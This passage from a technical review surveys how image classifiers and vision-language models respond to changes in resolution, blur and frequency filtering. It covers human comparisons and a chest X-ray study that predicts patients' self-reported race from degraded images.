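| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 77.9% | 78.4% |

The row for 224 serves as a control. Retraining added almost nothing at the original size, so the gains at other sizes come from adapting to the new size and not from the extra training itself. Training at 224 and adapting to 384 was also faster. It took 151.5 hours on one graphics processor, while training at 384 from the start took 348.5 hours and reached only 78.2%.

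Touvron and colleagues also tried to correct the pooled values without retraining, using a formula that mapped their overall distribution back to the usual one. Accuracy at 64 pixels stayed at 29.4%, possibly because the features don't all shift in the same way, so a single formula can't correct them.

A test on shrunken pictures can't show by itself why a classifier's accuracy falls. The 224-trained network lost 47.6 points when the pictures shrank to 64 pixels. A network trained at 64 scored 63.2% on the same pictures, so missing information can account for at most 13.8 of those points. Retraining the last layers of the 224-trained network recovered 12.3. The remaining 21.5 points could mean that the filters depend on fine detail or that they respond poorly to small objects. The 12.3 points are also ambiguous, because retrained last layers can shift weight from fine features to coarse ones.

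This work set accuracy records that have since been surpassed. Adapting a much larger network, trained beforehand on 940 million photographs, raised its score from 85.4% to 86.4%, the highest ImageNet accuracy reported at the time for a single crop per picture. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) reached 88.5% with EfficientNet, a family of networks of increasing size, in a follow-up also titled *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. Among the versions trained without extra data, the smallest gained 1.7 points, but the two largest gained only 0.1 and 0.2, about as much as accuracy varies between training runs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set chosen to match the original, the smallest gained 2.3 points and the two largest lost 0.3 and 0.2.

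### Training one model for several resolutions

A network can also learn several sizes at once. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, trained each network on images of five sizes, from 96 to 224 pixels. All sizes shared filters and the last layer, but each had its own batch normalisation. In MobileNetV2, a small network, sharing the batch normalisation as well lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at 224 pixels and 2.3 at 96. Wang and colleagues also trained the predictions at each size to match a weighted average of the predictions at all five, a form of distillation.

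On 96×96 pictures, a ResNet-50 trained only at 224×224 scored 54.9%, and one trained only at 96×96 scored 70.7%. The network trained on all five sizes scored 70.2% without distillation and 72.7% with it. It also beat the 224-trained network on 224×224 pictures, so a network doesn't have to give up accuracy on large pictures to classify small ones well.

Apparent object size also helps to explain why training on two image sizes together can improve accuracy at one size and reduce it at the other. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller ResNet-18 on 224- and 96-pixel images together, without distillation, its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.6% at 224 pixels but fell from 62.6% to 61.8% at 96. Adding the 96-pixel images lowered the average object size in training, which brought it closer to the object size in 224-pixel tests. Adding the 224-pixel images widened the mismatch for 96-pixel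 tests.

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. *Native Visual Understanding* (Niu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that vision-language models handle large pictures. Some cut them into tiles, some combine a low-resolution encoder with a high-resolution one, and some process each picture at its own size and proportions.

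These designs still depend on the sizes used in training. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their encoder on pictures of up to 128, 256, 576, 784 or 1,024 patches. It works fairly well at sizes between these but not outside the range. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder at ten sizes from 128 to 1,152 pixels to reproduce the features of three other models. It labelled ImageNet pictures most accurately at 1,024 pixels. They also tested DINOv3, one of those three models, by giving each picture the label of the training pictures with the most similar features. DINOv3's accuracy peaked at around 192 to 256 pixels and fell at higher resolutions.

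Ranzinger and colleagues also describe a problem they call mode switching in the first encoder in their series. They had trained it to imitate two models at a low resolution and a third at a higher one, and it learned to produce a different kind of feature at each resolution. Shrinking a picture could therefore change which model the encoder imitated, even when the lost detail didn't matter. Training an encoder to imitate all the models at both resolutions solved the problem.

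### Separating object size from detail

Feeding a classifier a smaller picture simultaneously reduces the detail, the objects' size in pixels and the size of the grid before pooling. Shrinking the picture and then enlarging it to its original size, as Pathak and colleagues did with their foundation models, restores the object and grid sizes, but interpolation leaves the picture smooth. The table compares these and other test pictures for a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, using the 100-pixel object from the earlier example.

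| Test picture | Finest detail available at | Object width | Grid before pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 224 pixels | 51 pixels | 7×7 |
| 64 pixels | 64 pixels | 15 pixels | 2×2 |
| 64 pixels, enlarged to 224 | 64 pixels | 51 pixels | 7×7 |
| 64 pixels, on a plain 224-pixel canvas | 64 pixels | 15 pixels | 7×7 |
| 384 pixels | 384 pixels | 88 pixels | 12×12 |
| 224 pixels, enlarged to 384 | 224 pixels | 88 pixels | 12×12 |

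If the classifier fails on the 64-pixel picture but succeeds on its enlarged copy, lost detail did not cause the failure, because both contain the same detail. The picture on a canvas shows whether object size or grid size was responsible, because its objects are the same size as in the 64-pixel picture and its grid is the same size as in the enlarged copy, though the plain border is also unfamiliar to the classifier. The last two rows differ only in detail and interpolation, so comparing them shows whether a gain at 384 pixels comes from the extra detail or just from larger objects.

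Failure on the enlarged copy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may need the missing detail or may be reacting to the interpolation. Two checks are to repeat the test with other interpolation methods and to blur the 224-pixel picture without resizing it, using a σ of about 1.75, half the reduction factor of 3.5. If accuracy falls by a similar amount in every version, an artifact of one particular method is an unlikely cause. The classifier could still be failing because it is unfamiliar with smooth pictures, and only retraining can test for that.

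Studies that retrain the classifier at low resolution need the same controls. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained four kinds of network on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They used pictures at 224×224, the same pictures shrunk to 32×32, and the shrunken pictures enlarged back to 224×224. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 28% of its full-size accuracy with the 32×32 pictures and 72% with the enlarged ones, although enlarging them added no information. Across all the networks and both datasets, the small pictures gave 15–46% of full-size accuracy and the enlarged ones 53–72%. A researcher who had retrained ResNet-50 only at 32×32 might have concluded that most of the useful information was gone, when the network was a poor fit for such small pictures.

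Richter and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32×32 pixels. ResNet-18 scored 84.6% at that size, 92.8% when they enlarged the pictures to 224 pixels, and 86.8% at 1,024. A version of ResNet-18 designed for small pictures did almost as well without enlargement, scoring 92.0% at 32×32. Its receptive field, the area of the picture that can influence one value in the final grid, is 109 pixels wide, compared with 413 for the standard ResNet-18.

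They also placed the CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions on a black 160×160 canvas and trained a network on those. To see which layers were useful, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each one. The later layers hardly improved accuracy, as with plain 32×32 pictures. Enlarging the pictures to fill the canvas greatly changed how much each layer improved accuracy, so the usefulness of the layers depended on the size of the object rather than the size of the whole input.

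If retraining only the last layers restores most of a classifier's accuracy on small pictures, the unchanged filters were still extracting enough information from them. Repeating the retraining on enlarged copies of those pictures shows how much the result depends on size. Retraining at the original size, as Touvron and colleagues did at 224 pixels, shows how much accuracy improves from extra training alone.

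Vision-language models usually divide a larger picture into more patches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Res-Bench*, isolated the effect of patch count by adding blank borders, which increase the number of patches without changing the objects or their detail. Qwen2.5-VL answered 53.2% of 1,200 questions correctly with pictures 448 pixels on the longer side, and 59.8% with 896-pixel versions. Padding the 448-pixel pictures to 896 pixels produced about a third of that gain, raising the score to 55.3%. The effect was uneven, and padding to 1,344 pixels lowered the score slightly, so differences this small deserve some caution.

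Tiling creates a further problem, because the number of tiles can change abruptly at certain picture sizes. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a picture for which a one-pixel difference in height changed the number of tiles in MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four to two and the model's answer from 24, which was correct, to 1. They also compared pairs of pictures one pixel apart in seven models. Answers switched between right and wrong an average of 5.6 percentage points more often when the one-pixel difference crossed a size at which the number of tiles changed.

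To separate the effect of the pixels from the effect of the processing, Lin and colleagues processed the same picture in both ways, and processed both pictures of a pair in the same way. In all four model families they tested this way, changing the processing altered more answers than changing the picture. They also examined 300 errors caused by changing the processing. In 59.3% of them, the model could still read the correct answer from the picture when told what to read.

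## Blurred photographs given to people, trained classifiers and retrained classifiers

Blurring a photograph leaves its objects the same width in pixels, so a classifier's failure on the blurred copy can't be due to a change in object size. The classifier may rely on the detail that blurring removes, or it may not have been trained on blurred pictures. To find out which, researchers have given degraded photographs of everyday objects to people, to ordinary classifiers and to classifiers trained on degraded pictures.

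### Classifiers trained on normal photographs

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks trained on normal photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They took ten test photographs from each category and made copies with Gaussian blur at σ from 1 to 9 pixels, with random noise, with less contrast, and with JPEG compression at qualities from 2 to 20. Even moderate blur considerably lowered the accuracy of all four networks. At σ = 2, one of them mistook a Persian cat for a toy poodle. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality fell below 10.

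Dodge and Karam suggested that the networks may have depended on textures that the blur removed. They left retraining on degraded pictures to future work, so they could not rule out that the networks did worse because blurred pictures were unfamiliar. Their JPEG result fits both explanations. JPEG compression keeps bold fine patterns that blur removes, and the networks had also trained on compressed pictures, because ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files.

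*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this kind of experiment into a standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test photographs, and researchers are not supposed to train networks on the corrupted versions. The score for each corruption is the network's total error over the five strengths divided by AlexNet's. For example, ResNet-50 scored 75% on defocus blur, where AlexNet's average error was 82%, so ResNet-50 misclassified about 61% of the pictures. The table converts some of the scores to accuracy in the same way. SqueezeNet is a small network about as accurate as AlexNet on normal photographs.

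| Test photographs | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 58% | 76% |
| Defocus blur | 18% | 18% | 39% |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 17% | 15% | 27% |
| Pixelation | 28% | 22% | 45% |
| JPEG compression | 39% | 19% | 53% |

ResNet-50 was more accurate than AlexNet on every kind of picture. But defocus blur lowered its accuracy by about as many points as it lowered AlexNet's, and pixelation and JPEG compression lowered it by more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate without becoming much more robust.

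AlexNet and SqueezeNet did equally well on defocus blur, but JPEG compression reduced SqueezeNet's accuracy by more than twice as much as AlexNet's. A network's sensitivity to JPEG compression is therefore a poor predictor of its sensitivity to blur.

Blur can also make an object unrecognisable to people, so Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared three networks with people on twelve kinds of distortion in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. In the blur experiment, six people each classified 1,280 greyscale photographs, with σ from 0 to 40 pixels. They saw each photograph for only 200 milliseconds, whereas Torralba's observers had studied small pictures without a time limit. A noise pattern then interrupted further visual processing, and they had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers added up each network's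 probabilities for all the ImageNet categories within each everyday category, so confusing two breeds of dog did not count as an error.

People tolerated blur much better than all three networks did, so at least some of the blurred photographs still contained enough information to name the object, which the networks failed to use. As blur increased, people's answers stayed fairly evenly spread over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 became more confident under the strongest blurs.

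Geirhos and colleagues saved the blurred photographs in a lossless format because JPEG compression had affected an earlier experiment with low-contrast pictures. In that experiment, people scored 2.7 points higher when the files were lossless. Lowering the contrast can make detail so faint that JPEG compression removes it.

### Training on degraded photographs

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a network trained on sharp photographs and trained it further on a mixture of sharp and blurred ones. After only three passes through the training pictures, it had recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on blurred photographs. They concluded that the original drop came mostly from training on sharp pictures alone. The benefit partly carried over to other kinds of blur; for example, networks trained on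 simulated camera shake also improved on out-of-focus pictures.

Yedla and Dubey doubled their training sets by adding a filtered copy of every picture, choosing a low-pass or high-pass filter at random. The table gives accuracy before and after this change on test pictures filtered with σ = 1.5 and a window 7 pixels wide. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Tiny ImageNet, before | Tiny ImageNet, after |
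|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 95.0% | 93.9% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Low-pass (coarse structure kept) | 16.1% | 82.9% | 25.5% | 49.7% |
| High-pass (fine structure kept) | 22.0% | 84.4% | 2.7% | 28.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra training recovered 85% of the accuracy lost to blur and lowered accuracy on normal pictures by one point. On Tiny ImageNet it recovered only about half, but Yedla and Dubey kept the first seven layers of that network fixed and trained it for just 20 passes, so the result doesn't prove that the blur had destroyed the information needed to recover the rest.

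Geirhos and colleagues also trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion but did poorly on most others. The one trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. People can hardly tell the two kinds of noise apart. When the researchers trained a network on eight distortions at once but left out one of these two noises, its accuracy on that noise was still only 11–14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it and 6.25% for random guessing.

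Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found much broader benefits from blur. They trained eight network designs in three ways on greyscale versions of the ImageNet photographs:

- on sharp photographs only;
- with weak blur, where 69% of the photographs were sharp and most of the others had σ = 1, to imitate how often objects are out of focus in daily life;
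- with strong blur, where σ was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels equally often, to imitate the lower resolution of vision away from the centre of gaze.

Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 distortions in an extended version of ImageNet-C. Training with strong blur helped with every kind of blur and pixel noise, and with pixelation and JPEG compression. It did not help with fog, snow, frost or changes in brightness and contrast.

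One likely reason is that training with strong blur made the networks respond to coarser patterns. When Jang and Tong showed the networks striped patterns, units in the strong-blur networks responded most to the lowest spatial frequencies, while units in the ordinary networks responded most to the highest. A network that responds mainly to coarse patterns should be less affected by pixel-to-pixel noise, but fog and low contrast weaken coarse patterns too.

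Jang and Tong present their result as evidence against the earlier claim that training on one distortion doesn't help with others. Differences between the experiments could explain part of the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast of their pictures to 30% before adding noise and trained on about a fifth as many photographs. Whether training on one distortion helps with another probably depends on which features the network learns to use from the first.

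### Blur training and human vision

Jang and Tong also tested whether blur training makes networks more like the human visual system. They used brain scans of ten people looking at normal, low-pass and high-pass pictures. For each brain area, they found which pictures produced similar responses and checked whether the same was true in a network. The blur-trained networks matched the brain better overall, in both early and later visual areas. These networks had no advantage on the low-pass pictures alone, but they matched better on high-pass pictures, which they had never trained on. People's early visual areas responded in much the same way to different high-pass objects, while ordinary networks distinguished between them more than those brain areas did.

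Strong-blur networks better predicted the responses of individual monkey neurons in the first two visual areas, but not in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, two later areas where neurons respond to more complex shapes.

Jang and Tong tested behaviour with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog filled in with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the outline, out of all those that name either the outline or the texture. Strong-blur networks had a shape bias of over 60%, well above that of ordinary networks but far below people's 96%. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, had found little or no improvement in recognising overall shape. Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also improved only slightly, so the strength of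 the blur probably matters.

### Results from 2026

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) made OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 behave more like people by blurring its test pictures, without further training. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 is a large model trained on about two billion picture-text pairs. The test pictures came from 17 experiments in which people had also sorted them into 16 categories, and most already contained some other distortion.

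Besides accuracy and shape bias, they measured error consistency, which shows whether a model and a person tend to get the same pictures wrong. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where agreement is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of the pictures by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

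| | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |
| Model, no added blur | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Model, pictures shrunk to 64×64 and enlarged | 75% | 91% | 0.35 |
| Model, blur with σ = 2.5 | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |

Shrinking the pictures to 64×64 and enlarging them again is equivalent to a blur of about σ = 1.75, which fits its smaller effect. Blurs stronger than σ = 2.5 kept raising the shape bias but eventually made the model's errors less like people's. Wolff and colleagues argue that the best blur filters a picture roughly as the eye and early visual system do when a person sees it for 200 milliseconds.

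Their experiment also showed that Imagen's generative training isn't needed to explain its unusually human-like errors. Imagen is an image generator adapted to classify pictures, and earlier researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures might cause these errors. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64×64 pixels, and shrinking OpenCLIP's input to the same size gave it a higher error consistency than Imagen's 0.31.

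Sensitivity to blur varies between models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of compressed models, reports that Tu and colleagues tested 84 models of the same general type as OpenCLIP and found that the design of the image encoder made a large difference.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two Qwen models and one LLaVA model on twelve sets of questions, with seven levels of blur. Many answers stayed the same at every level, even when the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. Saxena and colleagues' tests without pictures showed that a model can get some answers from the question alone.

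### From an accuracy drop to reliance on detail

Dodge and Karam's suggestion that their networks depended on texture can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. The classifier's accuracy falls when the test photographs are blurred.
2. Blur removes only fine detail.
3. If accuracy falls, the classifier relied on whatever the blur removed.

It would follow that the classifier relied on fine detail.

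Experiments can establish the first premise directly, but how much accuracy drops depends on the categories. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories differ only in small details. A classifier that mistakes one breed of terrier for another after blurring may need fine detail to separate breeds but not to recognise dogs. Sorting the same answers into 16 broad categories, as Geirhos and colleagues did, shows whether the classifier still gets the broad category right.

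Strong blurs weaken coarse patterns as well as fine detail. At σ = 9, Dodge and Karam's strongest setting, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels, or only seven times across a 224-pixel picture, keep just 21% of their contrast. At σ = 40, the strongest setting in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, even a single light-dark cycle across the picture loses almost half its contrast. A classifier that used only the outlines of large objects would also do badly on such pictures.

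Milder blurs damage outlines too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) correlated the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which are strongest at edges, before and after filtering. The correlation was 0.58 for a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 and 0.86 for a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour and so smooths fur while keeping outlines fairly sharp. The bilateral filter also left more fine detail in place, so part of its higher correlation comes from being milder. Still, a classifier that fails after Gaussian blur but not after bilateral filtering may have needed sharp outlines more than texture.

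The third premise doesn't account for a network's unfamiliarity with filtered pictures. Yedla and Dubey's CIFAR-10 network scored 16% without fine structure and 22% without coarse structure, which under this premise means it relied heavily on both. Perhaps it did, but it may also have scored poorly because both kinds of filtered picture looked unlike anything in its training set. A network of the same design scored over 80% with either kind of structure alone after training on filtered pictures.

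Defenders of the argument can reply that retraining produces a different network. The original classifier may recognise leopards by their spots, while one retrained on pictures too blurred to show the spots may learn the shape of the body instead.

The reply is sound, and Jang and Tong's tests with striped patterns support it, since blur training changed which spatial frequencies their networks responded to most strongly. In an earlier experiment, they trained networks on pictures that gradually went from blurred to sharp. The networks first learned to recognise blurred objects, then quickly lost that ability as they learned to use finer detail. Networks of the same design can therefore rely on coarse or fine structure, depending on the images they were trained on most recently.

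Researchers have had the same dispute about heatmaps and similar methods, which rank the parts of a picture by importance. To check a ranking, they can remove the top-ranked parts and see whether accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues, whom *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes, objected that without retraining, the fall could come from either missing information or unfamiliar pictures, so they trained a new network on the altered pictures. But as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes, the test then uses the new network's weights instead of the original ones. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the new network can learn from information that the original ignored, so its accuracy may stay high even when the ranking correctly identified what the original had used.

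The reply answers one objection to the argument but doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the original classifier's coarse features may have stopped working properly on unfamiliar pictures. Retraining only the last layer, as Touvron and colleagues did for new image sizes, can show whether those features still contained enough information to classify the pictures.

Wolff and colleagues' test using pictures with conflicting outlines and textures provides more direct evidence, because the model's weights stayed the same. Of the answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 40% matched the texture without added blur and 4% did with it. The model therefore used texture when it was available but could still recognise shapes without it.

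The classifier's errors can also help to distinguish the explanations. If missing detail is the problem, the classifier should mostly confuse categories that look alike when blurred. If its features no longer work on the altered images, it may give the same few answers whatever the picture shows. Geirhos and colleagues found an extreme case with strong uniform noise, where ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle.

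### Removing other information for comparison

A drop in accuracy under blur is stronger evidence that a classifier relies on fine detail if the same classifier stays accurate when researchers remove something else. Burgert and colleagues removed texture with the bilateral filter. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, which keeps the fine detail within each piece. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept.

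| | Texture smoothed | 3×3 pieces shuffled | 6×6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and not on texture. The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the distortions differed in strength. By their measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while shuffling into 6×6 pieces left 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet.

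People and networks received the same distortions, so comparing the rows avoids the problem of unequal strength. Smoothing lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only 2%, so losing fine detail still affected this network far more. Modern training reduced the loss without changing the network's basic design. But some modern training methods hide or rearrange parts of pictures, so the shuffled photographs may have been more like the better-trained networks' training images.

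An average can also hide large differences between categories. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and found that shuffling did more damage than smoothing in 88% of them. The exceptions, such as zebras, spider's webs, corn and stone walls, have patterns that remain recognisable in small pieces. Smoothing was unusually damaging for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the stingray and the bath towel. If fine detail matters mainly for categories like these, a moderate drop in overall accuracy may combine large drops in a few categories with little change in many others.

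The type of picture also matters. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of images, smoothing hurt performance most on aerial and satellite pictures, where fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour substantially hurt performance. Smoothing caused moderate losses on tissue and blood-cell images and had little effect on pictures of the retina and skin.

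## Chest X-rays: predicting a patient's race from degraded images

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image classifiers to do it, with very good results. The researchers then shrank, blurred and filtered the X-rays to find out what the classifiers were using. Some classifiers still worked on images that no longer looked like X-rays, but the tests did not show what information they relied on.

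### The data and the measure

The race labels were self-reported. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category, and they note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. There was no known anatomical sign of race for a classifier to find. But self-reported race can correlate with a patient's hospital, age, state of health or type of examination, and any of these may affect an X-ray.

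The main data were about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The models classified patients as Asian, Black or White. The researchers left out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups too small to analyse.

The results are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers abbreviate as AUROC). The AUC for "Black", for example, is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is. About 5% of CheXpert's patients are recorded as Black, so a classifier that gave every patient the same low "Black" score would be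 right about 95% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

If a classifier has only a single yes/no cue, its AUC is easy to work out:

AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2,

where p is the share of one group's pictures that have the cue and q is the share of everyone else's. A cue found in 60% of one group's pictures and 40% of the others' gives 0.6. To reach 0.98, the two shares would have to differ by 96 percentage points.

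A ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached an AUC of 0.98 on MIMIC for all three groups. Classifiers trained on one of the collections and tested on another scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Patient characteristics that might explain these scores predicted race much less accurately. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65. Limiting the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95, though some bone may have remained visible.

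A classifier trained on MIMIC data with equal disease distributions scored only 0.75, which fits less well than the other results. Either disease was a more useful cue than the diagnoses alone suggest, or balancing the data left too few images to train on.

### Retraining and test-only degradation

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the design of each experiment. Some experiments retrained the network on degraded images, while others degraded only the test images. The table combines results from both versions, all on the MIMIC dataset. Most of these experiments used a DenseNet-121, which scored about 0.94 on normal X-rays.

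| Change to the X-rays | Design | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 160×160 pixels or more | Retrained | Above 0.95 |
| Shrunk to 4×4 pixels | Retrained | 0.63–0.66 |
| One ninth of the picture blacked out | Retrained | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the picture kept | Retrained | 0.60–0.88 |
| Random noise added | Test only | 0.74–0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | Test only | 0.64–0.72 |
| Region marked by a heatmap hidden | Test only | 0.67 or more |
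| Lungs hidden | Test only | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs hidden | Test only | 0.68–0.74 |

The figures for blur and noise are uncertain. The ranges in the table match the text of both versions of the paper, but a table in the paper's earlier version lists 0.59–0.64 for blur and 0.64–0.72 for noise. With either set of figures, blur removed most of the network's advantage over guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because the network was tested on blurred images but not trained on them.

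Banerjee and colleagues avoided this problem in the resolution experiment by retraining. AUC was 0.90–0.92 at 80×80 pixels, 0.78–0.79 at 32×32 and 0.72–0.74 at 16×16, so a network can do much better than chance without fine detail. The lower scores may understate how much information about race the small images contain. Banerjee and colleagues mention only resizing the X-rays, and if they didn't enlarge them again, the network may have been poorly suited to such small inputs, as happened in Richter and colleagues' experiments.

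A 4×4 X-ray has only 16 grey values, but they can show how bright the picture is, how much of the frame the body fills, and perhaps whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the side. People can also beat chance at naming scenes from pictures that small, which makes the result less surprising. By the formula above, a single yes/no cue would give an AUC of 0.63 if its frequency differed by 26 percentage points between the groups. That is a large difference, but several weaker cues could together produce the same score. None of these cues could be a scanner's fine grain, because a 4×4 picture is too coarse to preserve it.

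### Why success at every frequency doesn't identify the cue

The filtering experiments also retrained the networks. Gichoya and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each X-ray and drew a circle around the lowest frequencies. The low-pass filter deleted everything outside the circle and the high-pass filter deleted everything inside it. A pattern's distance from the centre of the circle is the number of cycles it completes across the picture, so a low-pass filter with a diameter of 10 keeps patterns of up to five cycles. (One caption in the earlier version calls these diameters radii, which would double all the frequencies given here.)

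With the low-pass filter, AUC fell sharply only at a diameter of around 10, when the images were already badly blurred. With the high-pass filter, AUC remained high for diameters up to 100, where the filter leaves only patterns of more than 50 cycles across the image. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these images were X-rays.

Banerjee and colleagues also trained networks on single bands of frequencies. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing White patients from the others.

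| Diameters kept | Cycles across the picture | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 5–12.5 | 0.86 |
| 25–50 | 12.5–25 | 0.86 |
| 50–75 | 25–37.5 | 0.87 |
| 75–100 | 37.5–50 | 0.85 |
| 100–125 | 50–62.5 | 0.84 |
| 125–150 | 62.5–75 | 0.75 |

Each of these bands is enough on its own for a fairly good prediction, but no single band is necessary. When the researchers deleted everything between diameters 50 and 150, AUC was still 0.90.

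A rough calculation shows how much the bands overlap. Suppose that the scores from each band follow bell curves of equal width, and that the bands carry unrelated information about race. Their AUCs would then combine as

z² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₆²,

where each z is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share equal to the AUC lies. For an AUC of 0.86, z is 1.08. The six bands together would give an AUC of about 0.99. The network trained on the whole range from 10 to 150 scored 0.91, so much of the information in one band probably repeats what is in the others. The network may also have failed to combine the bands well.

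This redundancy is compatible with almost any cue. The sharp border of a rib appears in every frequency band, as does a printed letter or the edge of the exposed area, and a machine that sharpens its images changes many bands at once. The network may also use several cues, such as overall brightness at low frequencies and sensor noise at high ones. Filtering shows which frequencies contain information about race that a network can use, but not whether that information comes from anatomy or processing traces, since both can appear at all of these frequencies.

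As these are retraining results, they also leave open which bands a network trained on complete X-rays would use.

### Hiding parts of the X-ray

Heatmaps did not reveal the cue either. Five radiologists reviewed a sample and found no anatomical structure that consistently mattered. Banerjee and colleagues then covered the marked region of each X-ray with the smallest rectangle that would hide it and tested the original network on the covered images. AUC fell to 0.79–0.88 in the earlier version of the study, and Gichoya and colleagues report that it stayed at 0.67 or more. The network could therefore still get information about race from the rest of the image. Part of the drop may have come from the rectangle itself, which the network had never seen in training.

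Information about race is spread widely but unevenly across the X-ray, so a marker in one corner can't explain the results by itself. Networks trained on one ninth of the picture reached AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 with each of the three pieces along the top, almost as good as with the whole picture, but 0.60 with the middle piece at the bottom.

The original network did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence–based cine cardiac magnetic resonance segmentation* reports something similar for heart scans. Classifiers that predicted race from these scans responded most strongly to regions outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artefacts. They remained accurate when the heart was removed from the images and did worse when the images were cropped tightly around it. Knowing that the cue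 lies outside the organ doesn't show whether it is part of the patient's body, such as fat, or an image artefact.

### Could the cue come from the X-ray machine?

Gichoya and colleagues argue that differences in how hospitals take X-rays don't explain their results. Their classifiers worked at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Classifiers trained on X-rays from a single machine model or a single hospital also did well. They add that all patients in MIMIC and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same procedures, "presumably independently of race".

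The models' success at other hospitals is good evidence that they don't rely on a quirk of one hospital, such as the scanner signatures that networks can pick up from tissue slides.

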